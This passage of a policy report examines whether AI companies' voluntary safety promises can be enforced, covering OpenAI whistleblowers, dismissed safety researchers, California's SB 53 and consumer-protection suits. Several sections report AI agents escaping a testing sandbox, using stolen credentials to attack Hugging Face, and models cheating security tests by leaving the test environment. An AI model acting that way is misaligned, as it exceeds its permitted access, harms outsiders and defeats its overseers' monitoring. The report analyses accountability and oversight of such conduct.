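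Altman replied the day after Vox's first article that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban applied to both sides.

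This 3 on the response scale is the best result any group of OpenAI employees has achieved in these cases. Every current employee would one day leave and face the same terms, so many people inside the company had a stake in the complaint.

In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission about restrictive agreements at OpenAI. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reported that the five senators who asked about computing power also asked Altman about these agreements. He replied publicly that OpenAI had voided the terms in May.

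On 4 June 2024, between these two episodes, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked for Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
2. to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
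3. to support a culture of open criticism;
4. not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated. Breaking a voluntary safety promise was normally legal, so an employee who exposed it had little protection. The signatories asked companies to make further voluntary promises. OpenAI pointed to the channels it already had, including an anonymous hotline, which rates a 1. The fourth request was the hardest to accept, because it would let each employee decide when the internal process had failed.

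### The Charter as evidence

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Most safety frameworks promise less. The Charter also states that the company's primary duty is to humanity.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company over its plan to restructure as an ordinary for-profit business. They argued that OpenAI had used its Charter and its non-profit control to recruit and reassure staff. By their account, Altman told a company meeting in late 2020 that non-profit oversight was paramount for putting safety ahead of short-term profit.

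In their brief, the twelve former employees described what managers had told them the Charter meant, which outsiders could not have known. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, had concluded that the Charter was a smokescreen that attracted idealistic people without restraining OpenAI. The group could consistently ask a judge to take the Charter seriously anyway, because people can rely on a promise whether or not the person who made it was sincere.

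A month later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. OpenAI attributed the decision partly to discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the restructuring. They probably influenced the decision far more than the brief did.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees raised safety concerns internally in 2026, months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to a *New York Times* report republished by DT Next, they emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. OpenAI also dismissed or was slow to act on other questions, including some about flaws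 in the software it used for day-to-day safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has internal channels for safety concerns and takes them seriously, but needs to improve its security practices faster. The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters had seen the messages, and OpenAI did not dispute them in its reply.

The executives gave a reason, so their response scores a 1. The *Times* did not report that either employee cited a published commitment. Nobody can be sure that better monitoring would have stopped the attack, although OpenAI's later work suggests it might have helped. In October the company said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the episode (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The test was easier because OpenAI built those monitors after the attack.

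Other employees had complained before these two. In November The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cited five people who described complaints to leaders and the board that began before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Those complaints were about a different risk, that outsiders would steal the company's technology. Some of the employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world.

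One of the newspaper's sources said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. The timing suggests the Hugging Face breach prompted this. A few weeks of public embarrassment had apparently achieved more than years of warnings from people who understood the systems.

The ignored emails later became useful to others. Twenty House Democrats raised them in a letter to Altman on 29 October, and complained that OpenAI had not mentioned them when it answered an earlier letter in August. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Written warnings from staff are among the strongest evidence of foreseeability a plaintiff could have.

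### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led a well-known paper on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which means reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development until safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff at the leading companies, including 394 at OpenAI, had signed a petition with that aim.

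OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three for quoting a promise. On 1 September, *The Information* had claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that investigators suspected a leak to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

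The three dispute the grounds. In their telling:

- Balesni had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs whose reasoning nobody can read. He removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Korbak had to talk to METR because that was his job, and OpenAI told him only that it objected to how he did so. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring.
- Wang still had access to an executive's inbox because the company had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes.

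OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI's research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, but did not say what the breach was, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

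Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext. It's plausible that they were, because the reasons shifted and were partly unwritten, and OpenAI even told the *Journal* that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox as such. But a company with secrets worth billions has good reason to investigate a leak. Disappearing messages would also have made it harder for the researchers to prove their innocence, even if, as Korbak says, they are a common security habit. Hundreds of OpenAI staff signed the same petition as Wang, so advocacy alone did not get people fired. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is inclined to believe the researchers but accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself.

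He also mentions an earlier case that might explain the silence. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner maintains that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI had told him which action it was dismissing him for, and the company looked worse when he repeated this in public.

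On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat from it. They also asked the company to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

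OpenAI responded within a day. Its research leaders said they agreed about monitoring, were "committed to embedding external assessors" and would announce details in the coming weeks. In a memo to staff, which it shared with reporters, the company said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. "Let's see how that pans out," Wang wrote, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

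The reaffirmation scores a 1. Denying the pledge a month after making it would have been embarrassing, and OpenAI said it was already finalising contracts with assessors, so the November programme would probably have gone ahead without the letter. The letter did make OpenAI restate its position five weeks before it published the assessors' terms.

Those terms partly answered the request for clear rules, since Apollo's list of approved employees leaves little doubt about who may talk freely to its assessors. But they are much narrower than the researchers had wanted. By contrast, under Anthropic's agreement with METR, staff should share information by default unless it falls into a listed category, such as model designs.

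Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but some of them have probably become more careful.

The House Democrats also asked what the three who were dismissed had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer. Their deadline was 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

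### Protection under California law

Employees in California no longer depend entirely on such promises. CalMatters (2025) reported that Senate Bill 53 would protect whistleblowers at companies like Google and OpenAI from 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a large developer that does not follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Breaking one kind of safety promise is therefore now illegal, which changes the situation the 2024 letter complained about.

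According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law gives employees two levels of protection. Any employee of a developer can report the company for breaking the law, which includes departing from its own framework. *Covered employees*, whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law. Section 1107 of the California Labor Code (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee.

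Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the person who made the report every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in the disclosure.

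An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for a court order while the case continues, and recover legal fees after winning. The employee first has to show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons, which is a legal version of the counterfactual test. If Korbak or Balesni sued and met the first requirement, OpenAI would have to tell a court what the undisclosed breach of trust was.

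The employees might not qualify for protection. Their warnings to managers about monitoring could qualify if a court accepted that they had reasonable cause to see a specific and substantial danger. Their messages to Greenblatt almost certainly would not, because the law does not list outside researchers, journalists or the public among those who may receive a report. Employees who want protection have to raise the concern only with the company or the government.

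Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, and reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Outside assessors are not employees either, so the protections don't cover METR and Apollo staff working at AI companies. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch consider the rights unprecedented but think they place a heavy responsibility on employees and that much depends on how the state interprets the law.

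The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives before July could hardly have predicted that inadequate monitoring would cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They could more easily have reported a breach of the company's framework, if the framework promised the monitoring they found missing. A vague promise would not have helped them, nor would a specific one that OpenAI had made only in a blog post or an interview. Altman's pledge on employee-like access has the same weakness unless OpenAI writes it into its framework.

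It is too early to say how well this works. The law exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the attorney general need not publish anonymised figures until 2027. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, a former xAI engineer has sued in a California court, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot.

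For now, a written promise mostly gives employees something to cite when they object. An employer that dislikes the objection can still find another reason to dismiss them. Balesni has described the week he left OpenAI, while assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in their access. Mowshowitz quotes him as having asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already committed to employee-like access. Balesni wrote that nobody had a good answer.

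## Can courts and consumer-protection agencies enforce a promise made for publicity?

Breaking a public promise is not usually illegal. A contract requires an exchange, and a company that posts a safety policy on its website has normally made no agreement with its readers. But American consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading the public, which a company may do by advertising a safety practice it does not follow. In 2026 ten US states sued OpenAI partly on this ground. Their claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

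### What makes a statement deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if:

1. the company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead people;
2. those people are interpreting the company reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

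The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone, and state laws work in much the same way. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's courts treat a statement as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. A promise made purely for publicity is therefore as enforceable as a sincere one, and it becomes easier to enforce if an internal email shows that nobody meant to keep it.

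Promises about the future are harder to enforce than statements about current practices. A company that sincerely promised in 2023 to test its models, then skipped the tests in 2025, may not have misled anyone in 2023. A regulator would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, had no reasonable basis for making it, or kept repeating it after learning that it was misleading.

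A company's usual defence is *puffery*, the argument that its words were praise or aspiration too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. In 2000, in a lawsuit Pizza Hut had brought against Papa John's, a US appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. But Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's, and alongside these the slogan became a misleading claim of fact. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought.

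The table applies these rules to four sample sentences that an AI company might publish.

| Sentence | What would make it false? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority." | Nothing that a court could easily measure | Puffery, unless more specific claims surround it |
| "Our models go through rigorous safety testing." | Little or no testing | Arguable, because "rigorous" is an opinion but "testing" is a fact |
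| "We will not release a dangerous model until we have sufficiently minimised the risk." | A release without any honest judgement about the risk | Enforceable in extreme cases only |
| "We test every model before release." | One untested model | A factual claim |

The first sentence comes from Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) quoted it from his response to two attorneys general who had written to the company about deaths linked to its chatbot. It would be very hard to sue over that sentence. The third sentence resembles the wording of OpenAI's safety framework, which leaves the judgement to the company, so a regulator would have to show that the company had not really made one.

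Even the last sentence leaves some room for evasion, because a company could run a ten-minute test on each model and be literally truthful. But the FTC considers the overall impression, and most people would take the sentence to mean a test whose result could have stopped the release.

### Privacy policies

The closest precedent is the privacy policy. In the late 1990s, American websites began to publish statements about how they handled personal data. No general federal law required this, and companies did so partly to persuade Congress that it didn't need to pass one. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) describes how the Federal Trade Commission turned these voluntary statements into obligations.

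Customers who sued over broken privacy policies mostly failed. Courts tended to see the policies as general statements rather than contracts, or found that the customers had lost nothing. The FTC needed neither a contract nor a financial loss. Some of its early cases show how far it could go:

- In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of passing members' information to marketers after promising not to share it without permission.
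- In 2002 it accused Microsoft of exaggerating the security of its Passport login service, although it had found no actual breach. Microsoft had to accept outside audits of its security for twenty years.
- In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children. The company had promised not to share customers' data, changed its policy, and then rented out data it had collected under the old one. It had to give up the $4,608 it had earned.

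The Gateway case is particularly relevant to AI companies because they can rewrite their safety frameworks at will. The FTC treated the old promise as binding for the people who had relied on it. Those customers were easy to identify because they had handed over data under the old policy. It is less clear who relies on a safety framework, since the people a future AI model might endanger have not handed over anything under it.

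Almost all of these cases ended in settlements, so courts seldom reviewed the FTC's reasoning. Solove and Hartzog argue that companies' lawyers nevertheless studied the settlements as if they were precedents. The agency at first enforced a company's exact words, but over time it came to expect reasonable practice in general. The voluntary promises thus gave it a basis for developing broader standards.

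The penalties came slowly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and can seek a fine if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating it. That is a 4 on the response scale. The result of the counterfactual test is also fairly clear. The United States had no general privacy law, so without the companies' promises the FTC would have had much less to enforce.

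The FTC has already used the same approach on claims about AI. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency has not accused any of them of breaking a safety promise, and the investigation may not lead to a complaint.

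### Nike and its factories

Privacy policies tell customers what will happen to their own data. Most AI safety promises concern what a company does inside its laboratories, which may make no difference to the person using its chatbot. A company could argue that such statements are part of a public debate about technology and that consumer law doesn't cover them.

In the 1990s critics accused Nike of buying shoes from Asian contractors who mistreated their workers. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage and that it protected them from physical abuse. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that such statements were false.

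The US Constitution protects mistaken statements in political debate much more strongly than it protects misleading advertising. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three, after considering who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike was a seller addressing actual and potential customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to promote its sales. The statements were therefore commercial speech, even though they responded to public criticism and were not about how well the shoes worked.

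The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on it. Nike then settled by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The payment does not fit well on the response scale because it was a real cost that no authority imposed.

Kasky had lost no money. In 2004, California's voters changed the law to require private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, so someone in his position could no longer sue. The state's attorney general still can. The people most likely to notice an AI company's broken promise, such as watchdog groups and former employees, therefore usually have to persuade an official to bring the case.

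### Florida and the eight states

Florida filed the earliest of the 2026 suits, on 1 June, against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and trustworthy while knowing that it was none of these. It links the chatbot to several suicides and killings, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people.

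The statements Florida objects to differ considerably in how well they would withstand a puffery defence. OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" is close to the first sentence in the table above. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is a boast that most people would discount. OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent clearly outperformed people on realistic data-science tasks is easier to check, though little in the suit depends on it. Florida also complains that OpenAI's advertisements show the chatbot helping to run a farm and a family food business without mentioning that the chatbot makes mistakes.

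The strongest of these claims is probably the assurance to parents that teenagers can use ChatGPT safely, because parents care about this and the state can compare the assurance with how the product works. Florida alleges that the free version does not check users' ages, that children can use it without linking their accounts to a parent's, and that parents who link accounts receive alerts only in limited situations.

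These are mostly advertisements, and none is a voluntary commitment like those companies gave the White House. Florida is using consumer law in the ordinary way. PPC Land (2026) reported that the suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants a court to make OpenAI change how it collects data from children under 13, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment to the Associated Press, whose report appeared on PBS News. The case has not gone to trial.

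On 14 October eight more states sued separately in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to an Associated Press report in Arab News, the suits rest on state consumer-protection laws, which generally allow attorneys general to seek court orders and civil penalties. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages self-harm, and that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The claim about testing is closer to a safety commitment than anything in Florida's list, although the meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute.

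OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, that outside experts review its policies, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and many of the alleged harms may have happened before then. If so, the timing would matter more for a court order about future conduct than for penalties. The cases were pending in November and might end in a settlement, as a similar group did in August, when Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram.

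### The Hugging Face attack and California's suit

California's case concerns an internal OpenAI test in July 2026. The company was running two models, one of them unreleased, in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. Agents running on these models escaped onto the internet. According to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. Around 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

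OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that models from several developers, not just OpenAI, had tried to cheat on security tests by leaving the test environment instead of solving the task.

A coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI in August. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One alleges misleading statements and unauthorised access under the Unfair Competition Law. The other alleges that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

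The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI made these assurances, and that they were misleading:

- that it conducted its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight;
- that it monitored its models robustly during development;
- that it tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real-world damage.

The state counters that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents include far more than successful attacks on outsiders. After the breach, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

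The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report on the complaint, identifies one of those policies as the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous and robust monitoring. If the report is right, this suit comes closer than the other 2026 suits to enforcing a safety framework.

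California wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, removal of the nuisance, surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state therefore still does not know the full number and nature of the incidents.

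OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. The first point is factually reasonable, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. It may help OpenAI on the nuisance claim, where a judge weighs the risk of an activity against its value. It helps less against the deception charge, because other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI described its own monitoring accurately.

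OpenAI could also argue that its statements about sandboxes were not material because ordinary customers never read them and would not have cared. California's ruling against Nike suggests that buyers may care how a company operates even when that doesn't affect the product. A business deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its systems would care more directly. But Hugging Face, the main victim, was not misled, and it would have suffered the same attack if OpenAI had said nothing about monitoring.

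OpenAI has also warned publicly about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state cites these warnings as evidence that the company knew of the danger, while OpenAI might cite them to argue that it never hid the danger. IBTimes UK noted in November that no court had ruled on either claim.

### What the promise adds

To apply the counterfactual test, suppose OpenAI had never published anything about safety. The table lists the main kinds of claim in these suits, related private suits and possible future suits, and whether each would survive in that case.

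| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Does it need a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | The conduct unreasonably endangers a community | No |
| Product liability | A defective product, or a missing warning, injured someone | No |
| Unauthorised access | The defendant knowingly entered a computer system without permission | No |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm | No, but a promise can be evidence |
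| Negligent undertaking | The company took on a protective task, did it carelessly and so increased the danger or let down people who relied on it | Usually some promise or voluntary action |
| Deception | The company was likely to mislead people about something material | Yes, or a misleading omission |

California would very probably have sued OpenAI even without a safety promise, since an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is reason enough. Private plaintiffs can also sue without relying on promises. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit that pleads negligence, defective design and failure to warn, alongside a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. So the existence of these cases is not evidence that promises create accountability.

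The promises still improve the state's position, partly because its other claims are uncertain. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's nuisance claim concerns dangerous testing, which is closer to a traditional nuisance such as storing explosives, but no court has applied the doctrine to AI agents. An unauthorised-access claim is difficult because computer-crime laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI will say that no person directed the agents to attack anybody. A deception claim avoids both problems because the state only has to compare what OpenAI said with what it did.

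A broken promise is also easier to prove than negligence. To show negligence, the state would need experts to testify about how a careful laboratory monitors its agents, in a field with few standards. If OpenAI had promised continuous monitoring, the state could instead show that there were gaps. Defenders of voluntary promises claim this advantage for them, and here it would apply in court as well as in the press.

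Penalties may also be larger. If the court counted only the roughly 80 admitted incidents, two defendants would owe at most about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court can count misleading communications instead. In a case over pelvic implants, California's courts ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million at $1,250 per violation, and they counted violations largely by how often its misleading materials had reached people. It is unclear whether a blog post about sandboxes would produce a similar count.

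The largest potential benefit of a deception claim is that it doesn't have to wait for harm. The FTC acted against Microsoft over a login service with no known breaches. In principle, a regulator could have challenged OpenAI's statements about monitoring in June 2026, before the agents attacked Hugging Face. None did, probably because outsiders could not see the gaps in the monitoring. The employees who had emailed executives to complain about the gaps could have told a regulator, but the executives had no reason to.

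OpenAI has so far answered the California suit only with explanations, so the quoted promises rate a 1 on the response scale. The company's new safeguards would rate higher, but it announced them in response to the attack, months before the state sued.

### The promise in OpenAI's founding documents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has obtained more from a promise that OpenAI wrote into its legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the charitable purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Attorneys general have a duty to see that charities use their assets for their declared purposes, so California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation asked Bonta to use this power in its *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*.

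In September 2025, attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware told OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). OpenAI completed its restructuring in October after accepting conditions. The non-profit kept control of the new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit's safety and security committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a *POLITICO* report, describes the agreement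 with California as binding.

This rates a 3 because OpenAI changed its plan and accepted outside conditions that it would not have chosen. Without its earlier promise to stay a charity, the attorneys general would have had no special say in how the company organised itself. They could enforce that promise because it was a legal dedication of assets, and the same sentence in a press release would not have given them that power.

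The conditions also have limits. The committee's power to stop releases could do little about the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. When Bonta sued over the attack, his two claims were unfair competition and nuisance, not breach of the agreement.

Elon Musk tried to enforce the same founding promise as a private person. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had promised him that it would remain a non-profit. Mathew (2025) reported in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI* that Bonta's office did not see how the suit served the public interest. Musk was also an awkward person to represent the public because he runs a competing AI company. OpenAI argued that he had waited too long to sue, a defence that any company accused of breaking an old promise can raise.

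A jury heard the case in the spring of 2026. The trial did not undo the restructuring, and the for-profit OpenAI Group that Musk objected to was still in place when California sued it in November. But the case brought out documents that the public would not otherwise have seen. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had to read from his private diary in court. In 2017 he had written that "[we] cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". Florida quoted the diary in its complaint a few weeks later. A company that breaks a public promise therefore risks losing in court and also having its private doubts about the promise used as evidence in later cases.

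### Negligence and share sales

An injured person can also use a company's safety policy as evidence of negligence. American courts usually let a jury see a company's internal rules, but breaking them does not automatically count as negligence. A company may have set itself a higher standard than the law requires, and judges are reluctant to penalise it for that. The rules are most useful for showing that the company knew about a danger and thought a precaution was feasible.

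Negligent undertaking can create a duty where none existed. Suppose a company announces that it alerts emergency contacts when a user seems suicidal, and a family stops checking on a relative because it trusts the system. If the company runs the system carelessly, it may be liable because the family relied on it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of this kind alongside several product-liability claims. Most safety frameworks would be hard to use this way, since few people have read them and hardly anyone has changed their behaviour because of what a framework says about model weights.

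Investors are more likely to have relied on a company's statements, and OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies that do so are liable for material errors in their offering documents, usually without proof that they meant to deceive. US securities law gives companies some protection for predictions, but not in an initial public offering. If a prospectus said that a company followed its safety framework when it did not, shareholders could sue over any resulting loss.

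Courts apply the puffery defence here too. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had allegedly violated, because such codes are aspirational. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing issued a statement calling the plane as safe as any that had ever flown. That statement alone might be puffery, but the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Boeing already knew of a safety problem in the flight-control software and was redesigning it. Boeing settled for $200 million in 2022 without admitting wrongdoing.

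Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If an AI company's agents attacked a hospital and the company's share price recovered within a week, shareholders would have little to sue over, and the patients could not sue under that law.

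## Do lawmakers turn voluntary promises into law, or treat them as a substitute for it?

In the findings at the start of Senate Bill 53 (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major AI developers had "already voluntarily established" the publishing of safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore made the reporting compulsory.

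The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 intended them to last until regulation arrived. But three years later, the White House was collecting signatures for another voluntary agreement.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on *large frontier developers*, meaning companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

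1. write a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including dangerous-capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally;
2. publish the framework on its website and comply with it;
3. review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
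4. publish a report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results;
5. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models, how it manages them, or whether it follows its framework.

A company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the violation's severity, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

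These duties would have changed some of the earlier disputes. Google would have had to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by the day of release. Calling the release experimental would probably not have exempted Google, because under the law a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic would have had to publish a justification when it revised its framework in 2025, although nobody would have had the power to reject that justification.

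SB 53 leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company, which describes its own approach to each topic and picks its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an idea of how much the frameworks contained when the law passed. It scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, but SB 53 sets no criteria of this kind, so a company with a thin framework has little to comply with.

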